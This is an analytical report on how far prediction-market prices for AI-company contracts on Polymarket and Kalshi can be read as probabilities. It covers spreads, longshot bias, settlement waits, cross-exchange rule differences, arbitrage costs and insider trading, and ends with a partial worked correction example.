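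This is consistent with the smaller discounts in convertible events because the two studies measure different things. Gebele and Matthes looked at the shares traders were surest about. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every purchase below 10 cents, including shares with a real chance of paying. Conversion can lower the price of a share on a company with no real chance to a fraction of a cent, while buyers still pay 5 cents for a share with a 3% chance. Having to wait for the payout makes it less attractive to correct a price that is too high, but it doesn't create the demand that raises the price.

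We can use the time until an AI contract settles to estimate how much of its low price could be due to waiting. The table gives 1 − D, in cents, at the lowest and highest of the three average returns that Gebele and Matthes estimated.

| Time to settlement | At 3.06% a year | At 6.89% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 years | 5.9 | 12.5 |

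Tying up money hardly affects the price of a contract on which company will have the top model at the end of the month. The effect is larger in Polymarket's event on which companies would reach first place by December 31, whose eleven cheapest contracts totaled 111 cents in mid-May 2026. Several companies could reach first place by then, so conversion couldn't hold down the total. With seven and a half months to go, waiting could account for 2 to 4 cents of each price, or roughly 20 to 45 cents of the 111. Subtracting the full 4 cents would still leave Alibaba, which was at 9%, at 5% or more.

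## Why do platforms disagree on the same AI question?

Contracts for the same event on one exchange share a set of rules, and a trader's cash sits in one account. Polymarket and Kalshi have separate rules and accounts. Their prices can differ because their contracts cover slightly different questions, in which case both prices can be right, or because the contracts cover the same question but trading to close the gap costs more than it earns.

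### What "best AI model" means on each exchange

Both exchanges settle their main best-model events using Arena (formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard based on votes by people who compare answers from two anonymous models. Arena's style control setting adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers, and switching it on or off can change which model ranks first.

The table compares the two events for the end of 2026. Kalshi's rules come from *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, a page by the reseller Solflare, and Polymarket's come from Orrery.

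| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Style control | Off | Off |
| Reading on December 31 | Probably 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Main criterion | Rank | Rank |
| If ranks tie | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Probably higher score, then alphabetical order |
| If a company without a contract wins | Every contract pays nothing | Polymarket can assign a placeholder contract to a new contender |

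The entries marked "probably" come from closely related contracts. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for a related event on individual models, specifies 10 a.m. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)* gives the alphabetical rule, under which Google would beat xAI if their scores tied.

These two events are about almost the same question. If a new model took first place at 11 a.m. on December 31, the contract on its owner would win on Polymarket and lose on Kalshi, but that is unlikely. The treatment of unlisted companies changes what the prices should total but not what the Anthropic contract is worth, because that contract loses on both exchanges if an unlisted company wins.

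Other events with similar titles differ more. Polymarket lists separate events with style control on. According to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*, the December 2025 edition used score instead of rank.

The deadline contracts differ too. Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if a company is first on any day before the closing date, but it counts only the ranking at 10 a.m. and excludes ties. Polymarket's event on which companies will reach first place by December 31 pays even in a tie. A contract on a company that often ties for first but seldom leads alone should therefore cost more on Polymarket.

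### Two right prices, nine points apart

Ties are common enough on Arena to matter. Arena scores have margins of error, and Kalshi uses a rank called Rank (UB) that takes them into account. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models that score higher by more than the margins of error, so models with overlapping margins can share first place.

Kalshi's 2026 rules use score to break a tie under Rank (UB), but its 2025 rules didn't. *Best AI at the end of 2025*, the page where Robinhood offered the Kalshi contract to its customers, states that all the contracts resolve to NO if two models tie under Rank (UB). So the 88 cents it showed for Google's Gemini was the price of a bet that Google would lead without a tie.

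In this invented example, one exchange uses the 2025 rule and the other breaks ties by score.

| Leaderboard on the day | Chance | Winner if ties pay nobody | Winner if score breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google alone in first place | 70% | Google | Google |
| Tie, Google has the higher score | 9% | Nobody | Google |
| Tie, OpenAI has the higher score | 5% | Nobody | OpenAI |
| OpenAI alone in first place | 16% | OpenAI | OpenAI |

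Google's fair price is 70 cents on the first exchange and 79 cents on the second. OpenAI's is 16 cents on the first and 21 cents on the second. These gaps would remain even if every trader agreed on the four chances.

Buying YES on Google for 70 cents on the first exchange and NO on Google for 21 cents on the second breaks even on average. The pair costs 91 cents and pays $1 unless the companies tie and Google has the higher score, in which case both shares lose. That happens 9% of the time, so the average payout is also 91 cents. A trader who missed the tie rule might mistake the pair for a guaranteed profit of 9 cents.

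### What it costs to close a gap

Now suppose the rules match, Kalshi's ask for YES on Anthropic is 62 cents, and Polymarket's bid is 65 cents. NO on Polymarket then costs 35 cents, so a trader can buy YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket for 97 cents and receive $1 whichever way the question resolves.

The trader pays a fee on each exchange. According to Le, Kalshi's standard fee for C contracts at price p is 0.07 × C × p × (1 − p) dollars, rounded up. That is $1.65 on 100 YES shares at 62 cents. Polymarket's current fee for technology contracts adds $1.14 on 100 NO shares at 35 cents. Together the fees reduce the $3 gap by $2.79, leaving a profit of 21 cents on an outlay of $99.79.

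The return also depends on how long the trader has to wait. The table gives simple annual rates for a 3-cent gap.

| | Settles in 1 month | Settles in 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| No fees | 37% | 3.1% |
| With fees, YES at 62 cents and NO at 35 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| With fees, YES at 10 cents and NO at 87 | 22% | 1.8% |

A trader who can earn 4.2% a year elsewhere would ignore the gap on Anthropic even with a month to go. With a year to go, the gap would have to reach nearly 7 cents to match that return. The interest Kalshi pays on open positions would lower that threshold somewhat. Both fees are highest near 50 cents, so the same 3-cent gap is worth much more on a long shot that settles soon.

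The exchanges don't recognize each other's shares. A trader with YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket is sure to receive a dollar at settlement if the two markets' rules match, but can't exchange the pair for cash before then, as someone holding both sides on Polymarket can. Selling both shares early means paying two spreads and more fees. At settlement, the whole dollar arrives on one exchange, and the trader has to move some of it to the other before repeating the trade.

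Many people can't trade on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi mainly serves Americans, while Polymarket runs separate US and international exchanges under one name. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi vs. Polymarket*, the US exchange opened in December 2025 and had 11% of prediction-market volume between November 5 and December 4, 2026, compared with 3% for the international exchange and 77% for Kalshi. A "Polymarket price" may therefore come from an exchange that some Kalshi customers aren't allowed to use.

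### When the same event pays differently

Buying YES on one exchange and NO on the other is safe only if both reach the same verdict. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket disagreed on whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced onstage, but it wasn't clear whether she sang. Kalshi paid 26 cents on YES and 74 cents on NO, based on the last price before it paused trading, Fortune (2026) reported. Polymarket decided that she had performed, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

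A trader with YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would have received 26 cents instead of a dollar. A trader with the opposite pair would have received $1.74. If a pair costs 97 cents, a 3% chance that both sides lose wipes out the expected profit, even without fees.

Kalshi soon used the last traded price again, for its contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by a certain date. Finance Magnates' *US Military Action Against Iran Exposes Split Between Polymarket and Kalshi Models* reports that some traders had expected immediate payouts once his death was confirmed.

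The exchanges also have different judges. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that Kalshi's staff decide its results, while disputed Polymarket contracts can go to a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who lose part of their stake if they vote with the losing side. The column describes several disputes on both exchanges and attributes all but one to ambiguous rules.

A leaderboard position is less open to dispute than a "performance", so this risk is probably smaller for best-model events, but it still exists. If Arena were offline at the deadline, the rules of Polymarket's June 2026 event would keep the contracts open until the site came back and then settle them on the first reading. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms let the exchange determine the payouts if it can't get a reading that day. A new model could take the lead between those two decisions.

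### How large are the gaps?

The broadest study, Gebele and Matthes's *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (January 2026), covers 102,275 non-sports events on ten exchanges from 2018 to August 2025. About 6% of these events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another exchange. In the most heavily traded combinations of these contracts, prices were typically 2–4% away from the point where arbitrage stops being profitable, after estimated fees and spreads.

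To find the matches, Gebele and Matthes first kept only pairs on different exchanges that had the same subject category and overlapped in time. They then compared numerical representations of the descriptions to find the 20 most similar events for each event. Finally, a language model compared the rules to decide whether two contracts paid out in the same circumstances, or whether one implied the other. A person independently labeled 1,000 of the pairs that reached this last stage and mostly agreed with the model. The false-positive rate was below 2%.

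The method failed on markets for the daily high temperature in New York. Neither the language model nor the human checker noticed that Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park while Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures. Gebele and Matthes found no other such error when they compared the stated rules and, where they could, the results. But a difference in rules that rarely matters can affect prices without changing the result. For example, a rule about ties can affect prices even in a year with no tie.

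Most of the gaps persisted rather than closing soon after news. In many equivalent pairs, a profitable trade was available nearly all the time both contracts were open, usually because one exchange's price stayed consistently higher. Interest lost while waiting for payment can't explain much of this, because linked events typically ran for several weeks, and at 4.2% a year an eight-week wait costs less than a cent per contract. Restricted access, the risk that the exchanges would settle the same event differently, and errors in the estimated trading costs are more plausible explanations. Those estimates used typical spreads instead of each contract's actual order book, so in a thinly traded AI market with wide spreads, they could imply a profit that nobody could have made.

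Their simulated trading strategy should make us even more cautious. It always bought the equivalent pair with the highest annual return and held it until settlement, earning 1,218.66% in 800 days from only 15 trades. That is an average gain of about 19% per trade, like buying a guaranteed dollar for 84 cents each time. A rule that picks the most extreme gap will also tend to pick mismatched contracts and prices that apply to only a few shares.

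The 2024 US presidential election had far more trading, with $3.3 billion on Polymarket and over $1 billion on Kalshi. Prices for Donald Trump differed by about 3 cents on average before election night, after estimated costs, and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. The rules differed here too, since Polymarket's contract depended on news organizations calling the race and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated in January. A called winner might never take office, so Polymarket's price could reasonably be a little higher. But that risk alone seems too small to explain a gap of several cents, and waiting about eleven weeks longer for Kalshi's payout would explain only about 0.9 cents at 4.2% annual interest.

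Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, report a larger average gap of 6.2 percentage points for the same election. But their figure overstates the disagreement, because six of their nine platforms were bookmakers, and Aktuğ and Torul didn't remove the profit margin included in bookmakers' odds.

Evidence from after August 2025 is thin. *Two Models of Event Finality*, an October 2026 study of how Polymarket and Kalshi finalize results, lists the matching of contracts across the two platforms as future work. In July 2026, Quantcha's *My latest complaint about France* found an ask of 17.8 cents on Polymarket and 18.7 cents on Kalshi for France, the favorite in its event. Kalshi's standard fee at that price is about 1.1 cents, more than the 0.9-cent gap. We can't infer much about other contracts from one popular one, but this comparison does at least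 match like with like.

### An 11-point gap made by averaging

In June 2026, a site that aggregates prediction-market prices showed the best-AI-model question at 24% on Kalshi and 35% on Polymarket. An 11-point gap between identical contracts would easily cover the fees on both exchanges, but each figure was an average over several contracts on different questions. One of Kalshi's was the best-coding-model contract, which, as Solflare notes, depends on LiveBench instead of Arena.

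Such averages can differ even if the exchanges agree on the price of every contract they share. Suppose both price one contract at 65 cents and another at 5 cents. The average is 35%. If Kalshi also lists a third contract at 2 cents, its average falls to 24%. These contracts are invented, but they reproduce the aggregator's two figures. The averages depend on how many unlikely answers each exchange lists, and they aren't prices at which anyone can trade.

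Comparing only the year-end contracts on Anthropic gives a gap of about 3 points. The Polymarket price was 67% in mid-June, and the two prices were recorded about a week apart. News could have moved either price by 3 points in that time, and the Polymarket event had so little trading that the gap could also lie within the bid-ask spread.

Dates matter as much as rules when comparing prices across platforms. Solflare has also shown Anthropic at 51% in Kalshi's year-end event, 16 points below Polymarket's 67%. If the two prices are from different dates, the gap might only reflect a change in the forecast over time.

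A second 11-point gap from June 2026 is harder to dismiss. Dune's figures for an OpenAI listing by December 31 were 64% on Kalshi and 53% on Polymarket. If people could trade at those prices, buying YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would have cost 89 cents, or nearly 92 cents with fees at the time. That is a return of about 9% in six or seven months, well above the roughly 2% that money would earn over the same period at 4.2% a year. Wide spreads, different definitions of a listing or a shortage of traders with access to both exchanges could each explain the gap. Finding out which would require comparing the two exchanges' rules and order books.

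### Which price moves first?

If one exchange reliably reacted to news before the other, its price would be the better one to quote after a model release. The evidence comes from the 2024 election, for which Aktuğ and Torul recorded prices every five minutes. They estimated each platform's information share, which is roughly the fraction of lasting changes in the platforms' common price that began on that platform. In a comparison of six platforms, Polymarket and the British betting exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85%. Polymarket led over five-minute intervals and Betfair over hourly ones.

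Kalshi wasn't among those six, because it had opened its election contracts only a month before the vote. In a separate analysis of that month, Kalshi seemed to contribute some information, but the tests couldn't distinguish it from less informative platforms. So the study doesn't establish that Polymarket leads Kalshi.

Aktuğ and Torul suggest that Polymarket was quick because a formula set its prices automatically. That explanation is doubtful because, according to Gebele and Matthes, Polymarket had replaced its formula-based pools with order books in 2022. Polymarket's measured lead may still be real.

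*Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites work by Ng and colleagues that identifies Polymarket as the price leader across platforms. It contrasts this with a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 contracts from the 2024 election cycle. In that study, Polymarket was the least accurate, at 67%, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 93% for PredictIt, a small exchange that capped the size of bets. Those scores may partly reflect which contracts each exchange listed, but an exchange can react first and still be wrong more often.

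None of this research concerns AI contracts, and Kalshi has become much larger since 2024. In a thinly traded AI market, the price may simply move first on whichever exchange had an active trader when the leaderboard changed.

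## How far do these distortions spoil forecasts about AI companies?

These errors usually come to a few points for an AI company priced near 65% and don't change who the favorite is. But even a smaller error can be as large as the price of an outsider at 2%. The table gives the likely size of each error in points. An asterisk marks a figure measured on other subjects, or calculated from such figures, which may not fit AI contracts.

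| Cause | Favorite near 65% | Rival near 20% | Outsider near 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 2.8 either way | 3.0 either way | 0.9 either way |
| Excess on unlikely answers | 1–6 too low* | 2–8 too high* | 0.4–0.8 too high |
| Waiting a month for settlement | Up to 0.4 too low* | Up to 0.4 too high* | Up to 0.5 too high* |
| Waiting a year for settlement | Up to 4.5 too low* | Up to 5.5 too high* | Up to 2 too high* |
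| Differences between exchanges | 2–4 either way* | 2–4 either way* | No estimate |

The spread row gives half the gap between bid and ask for three ranges in the Anthropic valuation event, whose bid-ask midpoints were 65.5, 18 and 1.5 cents. Traders had exchanged $319,365 across the event when Polymarket showed those quotes. The event on the second-ranked model had far less trading, and its spreads may have been several times wider.

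The second row adjusts the favorite and the rival using Le's calibration slopes for Kalshi contracts between a week and a month from closing. The slopes for sports, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment range from 1.09 to 1.42, and a slope of 1.42 turns 65% into 71% and 20% into 12%. Politics had a slope of 1.83, which would turn 65% into 76%. Nobody knows whether AI contracts behave more like politics or like sports. The favorite may even be overpriced rather than underpriced. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line to one-winner events on Kalshi, and it implies that a 65-cent YES share was about 0.6 cents too expensive.

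The settlement rows use a return of 6.89% a year, the highest of the three that Gebele and Matthes estimated. If D is today's value of $1 paid at settlement, the wait for payment can explain a price of P only if the true chance lies between 1 − (1 − P)/D and P/D. One year before settlement, D is about 0.936, so an outcome priced at 65% could have a true chance of 69.5%, and a company with no chance could trade at 2%. The last row shows the typical gap of 2–4% between linked contracts on different exchanges.

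Adding up a column would count some errors twice, because Le's slopes already include any effect that waiting had on prices. Combining only the spread and the excess puts the true chance at about 63–74% for the 65% favorite, 9–21% for the 20% rival, and 0.3–2.5% for the 2% outsider. These are rough limits, not confidence intervals. The error is largest in percentage points for the rival and largest relative to price for the outsider.

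### Two points on a favorite and on an outsider

Suppose a supplier would lose $10 million if a certain company had the top model at the end of the month, and it uses the market price as the probability. If that company is the favorite, with a true chance of 65% and a price of 63%, the supplier would estimate an expected loss of $6.3 million instead of $6.5 million, which is about 3% too low. If the company is an outsider with a true chance of 2% and a price of 4%, a 2-point error doubles the estimate, from $200,000 to $400,000.

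The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. If a forecast is wrong by e, its average score rises by e² whatever the true chance is, so a 2-point error adds 0.0004 in both cases. A logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the forecast and the true chance, so it penalizes the error on the outsider about seven times as much as the error on the favorite.

In October 2026, Meta's price in Polymarket's event on that month's best model rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after the company launched its Muse Wonder models, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). News probably caused the rise, but in a thin order book one trader could produce the same change. Suppose the bid is 0.6 cents and the ask is 2.4, so the midpoint is 1.5. If a buyer takes every share offered at 2.4 cents and leaves a bid at 2 cents, and the next seller wants 5, the midpoint rises to 3.5.

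### Long shots in Polymarket's Tech category

The Tech category in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data is the closest thing to a track record for AI contracts, but it is small. Traders spent $260.2 million, or 1.1% of the total, on 4,308 Tech contracts in 1,016 events. At least half of those events had a single contract, and the largest had 47.

| Shares bought in Tech | Return, contracts equal | Return, dollars equal |
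|---|---|---|
| Below 10 cents | −20.68% | −18.91% |
| 95% interval | −35.74% to −5.63% | −42.29% to +4.46% |
| 90 cents or more | +0.816% | +0.846% |
| 95% interval | +0.459% to +1.174% | +0.227% to +1.464% |

Under both weightings, cheap shares lose money and expensive ones gain a little, as usual, although the dollar-weighted interval for cheap shares includes zero. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compare the categories only on these two weightings. Across all subjects, the loss on cheap shares turned into a gain when each event counted equally, so the Tech loss might also shrink or reverse under that weighting.

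Across all subjects, the loss with contracts weighted equally was 6.30%, less than a third of the Tech figure. Sports accounts for much of the difference. It supplied 52% of the contracts with cheap purchases, and its long shots gained 2.43% on average. Tech's loss was closer to those in Politics (16.34%) and Culture (26.49%).

The outsider's entry in the error table comes from these returns. A loss of about 20% on a 2-cent YES share means the share is worth about 1.6 cents, so the price is about 0.4 points too high. A NO share on the same outsider costs 98 cents, and a gain of about 0.8% on it would mean the YES price is about 0.8 points too high. The two estimates can differ because they are based on different purchases.

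Even 0.4 points may be too much for a 2-cent share. Across all subjects, with each contract weighted equally, shares below 5 cents lost only 0.53%, which could easily be chance, while shares below 20 cents lost 14.93%. If Tech follows the same pattern, companies priced in the teens are more reliably overpriced than those at 1 or 2 cents.

Heavy trading doesn't seem to fix the problem. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked purchases of cheap contracts by how much money each contract had already attracted, comparing purchases only within the same category and month. The 25% of purchases with the least previous trading lost 4.08%, while the 25% with the most lost 28.72%. They give no confidence intervals for these figures, and a few popular long shots could account for most of the larger loss. Still, a reader can't assume that long shots are accurately priced just because an AI event is heavily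 traded.

### The best-model events

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of AI-company contract prices separately. The monthly best-model events look like a natural test, since the question is nearly the same each time. A proper record would give the favorite's price a month and a week ahead, and the winner. News coverage supplies only scattered prices, taken at varying times before the outcome.

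| Closing date | Favorite and price | Time of the price |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | Google, 99.9% | Last recorded price |
| End of March 2026 | Google, 74% | December 2025 |
| End of June 2026 | Google, 65% | December 2025 |
| End of June 2026 | Anthropic, 67% | A later quote, before closing |
| October 31, 2026 | Google, 70% | October 13, 2026 |
| December 31, 2026 | Anthropic, 67% | June 2026 |

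Only the 2025 event has good evidence of which outcome won, and its price was recorded too late to test anything. Coverage of the other events seldom included the result, so we can't calculate any kind of accuracy score from this record. Polymarket's trade history would supply the missing prices and winners, but nobody seems to have compiled them.

The two June prices show how quickly the favorite can change. Google and Anthropic can't both have won, so at least one favorite lost. Favorites priced at about 65% should lose about a third of the time, so this isn't evidence of bad pricing.

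The October prices were coherent as far as 吳 reports them. Google was at 70%, Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1%, which leaves about 3% for all other companies combined. With 18 days to go, the wait for settlement could have shifted any of these prices by only a fraction of a percentage point.

Even a complete record of monthly favorites would take decades to reveal a moderate error. If favorites priced at 70% win 75% of the time, a test needs about 336 independent events before the 5-point difference reaches two standard errors, which takes 28 years at one event a month. Real months provide less information than this assumes, because a company that leads in one month often leads in the next. Researchers will have to pool many kinds of AI contract, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did for Tech.

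Some of these events attract a lot of money. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* lists $31.1 million of trading across nine contracts, including $4.2 million on Google. The Microsoft contract was the most heavily traded, at $8.7 million, and ended at 0.1%. Some of that trading may have come from people buying nearly certain NO shares for a small return, so a large total doesn't mean people were trading on views about who would win. The nine final prices still added up to 100.7%, because each of the eight losers stood at 0.1%.

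### A 40% chance that Anthropic pauses training

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month." The same day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called that probability far too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore. The only reason it gave for trusting the figure was that traders have real money at risk. Neither the post nor the article gives the contract's rules, trading volume or spread, and both were published before the result was known.

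Coherence checks can't reveal errors in a single contract's prices, because its YES and NO prices add up correctly even when they are wrong. Under Polymarket's display rule, a listed probability of 40% could be the midpoint between a bid of 35 cents and an ask of 45 cents, or the price of an old trade in a contract with a wider spread.

The usual distortions couldn't turn a remote possibility into 40%. Across all subjects on Polymarket, shares at 35 to 40 cents paid out about 6 points less often than their prices implied, and correcting a 40% price by that much would give 34%. The three-week wait for payment would explain less than half a point. If the true chance was 5%, anyone who could buy NO at 60 cents would have expected to gain about 56% in three weeks, after fees. A gap between 5% and 40% would need some other explanation, such as very few shares on offer or rules that made a YES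 result much easier than the headline suggests.

The contract's rules matter a great deal because "Pauses AI training" could mean that Anthropic stops all training, delays one large model, or announces a pause that starts later. According to the article, a pause of any length would hit makers of chips, hardware and power equipment first. But a contract that pays on a brief pause in one project could be correctly priced at 40% even though such a pause would have almost no effect on chip orders.

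A single large trader might also have moved the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites theory and evidence that traders with enough money can hold a price away from the available information for a meaningful period. Its simulation adds a large biased trader to a market where other traders partly follow the price, so they may treat that trader's purchases as new information. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites more reassuring results from laboratory markets in which traders anticipated biased orders and allowed for them, and from real exchanges on which the effects of attempted manipulation soon faded. But a post or headline can spread a distorted price before it recovers.

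The result wouldn't show whether 40% was a good forecast, since an event with a 40% chance fails to happen three times out of five. A reader could judge the figure better with the rules and the order book from that morning.

### The leaderboard and the question behind it

An accurately priced contract can also mislead if readers think it covers more than it does. The best-model events are settled by which company is first on Arena at a set hour. 吳 presents the October prices as the market's judgment of technology companies' strength in AI development. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* treats a similar price as a forecast that Anthropic will stay ahead in AI. But the model that Arena's visitors prefer may not be the one that writes the best code, costs least for a given task or will earn its owner the most money.

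Let W be the event that Google ranks first on Arena and B the event that Google has the best model for the reader's purpose. Then

P(B) = P(B | W) · P(W) + P(B | not W) · P(not W).

Suppose the price of 70% for W is exactly right. Suppose also, using invented figures, that Google is the best choice for this reader in 60% of the cases where it leads Arena and in 15% of the cases where it doesn't. P(B) is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 46.5%, so a reader who used 70% as P(B) would be 23.5 points too high. If the 15% stays the same, the error is more than 10 points unless Google is the best choice in at least about four out of five cases where it leads Arena. No entry in the error table is that large for a favorite.

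Different rankings can favor different companies. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest coding score on LiveBench. Two months later, traders gave Google a 70% chance of leading Arena and Anthropic 23%. New models may explain part of the change, but a reader who wants a coding assistant should still look at the contract on coding scores.

This error is easier to remove than the others because the settlement rules are public, but it is also easy to miss because it doesn't show up in the prices. The prices can add up to exactly 100%, agree across exchanges and match past frequencies while a headline still gives the wrong answer to the reader's question.

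### Employees who already know the answer

Staff at AI companies sometimes know a launch date or a benchmark result before the public does, and some have traded on what they knew. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, the company's chief executive of applications, told staff about the dismissal in early 2026, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. It also reminded staff that they may not use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, according to Gizmodo.

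The same Wired report cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial-data company. According to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the analysis flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on events such as the launches of Sora and GPT-5. In the hours before OpenAI released its browser, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000. Another new account made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023. These patterns are suggestive, but a well-timed bet from a new account doesn't prove that the account's owner worked at OpenAI. Rumors circulate before launches, and a search for suspicious winners will also find some people who were just lucky.

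In the one case prosecutors have brought against an employee of a large AI company, they charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that he used an internal tool to see confidential data, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that the bets were on search trends, not on which company had the best model.

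Insider trading can make a price more accurate. If an employee knows that a model will launch tomorrow, starts buying YES at 30 cents and continues until the price reaches 80, everyone who looks at the price gets a better forecast. But the traders who sold at 30 cents lose money, and some may stop making offers.

How this widens the spread can be seen in a simple model. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying out, one trader in ten knows the answer, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the answer is YES, 55% of orders are to buy (10% from insiders and half of the remaining 90%). If it is NO, 45% are. A market maker who receives a buy order should therefore raise the estimated chance of YES from 50% to 55%, and one who receives a sell order should lower it to 45%. To break even, the market maker has to ask at least 55 cents and bid at most 45 cents, and this 10-cent spread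 comes entirely from the insiders.

On Kalshi, the effect seems to be milder. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* summarizes Bartlett and O'Hara's evidence that spreads were only modestly wider where market makers faced more informed traders. The makers could keep spreads narrow because customers who overpaid for YES covered part of their losses to insiders. But this leaves the YES price too high, so the reader may face less error from the spread and more from the overpricing.

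It is hard to say how much of the information in AI prices comes from insiders. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, cites research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They found that 3.14% of the accounts, about 54,000, produced most of the movement toward correct prices. They also identified 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on confidential information. Even if all 1,950 were among the 54,000, they would make up less than 4% of that group, though they could have a larger share of the influence if their bets were large.

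Nechepurenko tried to measure leaks directly. His score is the part of a contract's total price movement that occurs before the public news:

leakage = (price before the news − opening price) / (final payout − opening price).

If a contract opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents just before a launch and then pays $1, the price has made 40 cents of its 80-cent rise before the launch, so the score is 0.5. The method worked poorly for contracts with a deadline. He started with 12,708 contracts on military, regulatory and corporate events and could calculate a score for only 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed stable when he slightly shifted the assumed time of the news. Most of the typical scores were below zero, meaning prices had moved away from the correct answer before the event, partly because the price of any deadline contract tends to fall while nothing happens. So the study can't establish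 whether leaks are common or rare.

About seven in eight of the insider cases that Nechepurenko counts involved contracts on whether something would happen by a deadline. Contracts on a launch date or a training pause are of this kind, so they are a sensible place to look for insider trading. Arena's ranking depends on strangers' votes and rivals' releases, so an employee of one company has less of an advantage in betting on it. For the pause contract, only Anthropic's leaders could know the answer. If they and their staff stayed out of the market, the 40% was an outsiders' guess about a private decision.

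### How useful are the prices anyway?

The errors look smaller when compared with those of a forecast made without the market. Suppose Google's true chance in an event with nine companies is 70% and its price is 64%. Even a perfect forecast of 70% would have an average Brier score of 0.21, because the result is uncertain. The market's 6-point error adds 0.0036 to that score, while a reader who knew nothing and gave each company one chance in nine would add about 0.35. Although the price is visibly biased, it removes nearly all of the avoidable error.

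Srinivasan (2026), in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*, reports that prices across 2.24 million settled contracts behaved increasingly like probabilities as the event approached. This suggests that prices are more reliable for a month-end leaderboard contract in its last week than for a valuation contract that may have a year to run. But much of the improvement is inevitable because less can change in a day than in a year, and the average covers every subject on the exchange, not only AI.

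Traders who think they know better than the market often lose money. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six AI models traded on live exchanges. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8%, while on Polymarket they lost only 1.1% on average. The Kalshi losses suggest prices there were hard to beat after costs. They don't prove the prices were accurate, because a trader who picks contracts at random also loses the spread and the fees, and the models sometimes bet too much or too little on a correct forecast. The contest covered many subjects, so its results don't show how hard prices on AI companies are to beat.

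There are almost no direct comparisons between prediction markets and forecasters on questions about AI companies. In one of the few, the anonymous panel put Anthropic more than 20 points below Kalshi's bid in the LiveBench event, but a single disagreement can't show who forecasts better. A useful test would record both forecasts at the same moment, under the same settlement rules, for dozens of AI events, and compare their scores. It would also examine long shots separately, because errors on them hardly affect an average Brier score.

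The good record of prediction markets also may not carry over to AI contracts. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points out that much of the evidence for their accuracy comes from exchanges that strictly limited how much each person could bet. In a market on an AI event with a few hundred thousand dollars of trading and no such limit, one confident trader can have much more than an equal share of influence on the price.

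## How can a reader turn the prices into usable probabilities?

A reader can correct prices for spreads, missing answers, the wait for settlement and the favorite-longshot bias. The order matters because each correction changes the next one's inputs, and some corrections remove part of the same error. In the invented example here, six AI companies compete for first place on a leaderboard three weeks from now, and at most one can win. Prices are in cents.

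| Company | Bid | Midpoint | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 62 | 66 |
| B | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | **94** | **109** | **124** |

### Start from prices people can trade at

The first estimate of each answer's probability is the midpoint between the bid and the ask, but both prices should be available for a useful number of shares. Suppose the bid for F is 2 cents, one seller offers 10 shares at 4 cents, and the next offers 600 at 6 cents. The displayed midpoint is 3 cents, but someone buying 500 shares would pay almost 6 cents each, which puts the midpoint near 4. The table uses prices for 500 shares.

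A quote that lasts a few seconds can mislead too, so it helps to average prices over an hour or a day. Zang and colleagues do this for event totals, weighting each price by how long it lasted.

The midpoints total 109 cents, but the bids and asks leave no room for arbitrage. If one of the six must win and each true probability lies between its bid and its ask, A's chance is at least 58%. It is also at most 64%, since the bids for the other five total 36 cents. This range doesn't depend on why the midpoints total more than 100 cents, so a correction that puts A's chance outside it needs a good reason.

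### Leave room for a missing winner

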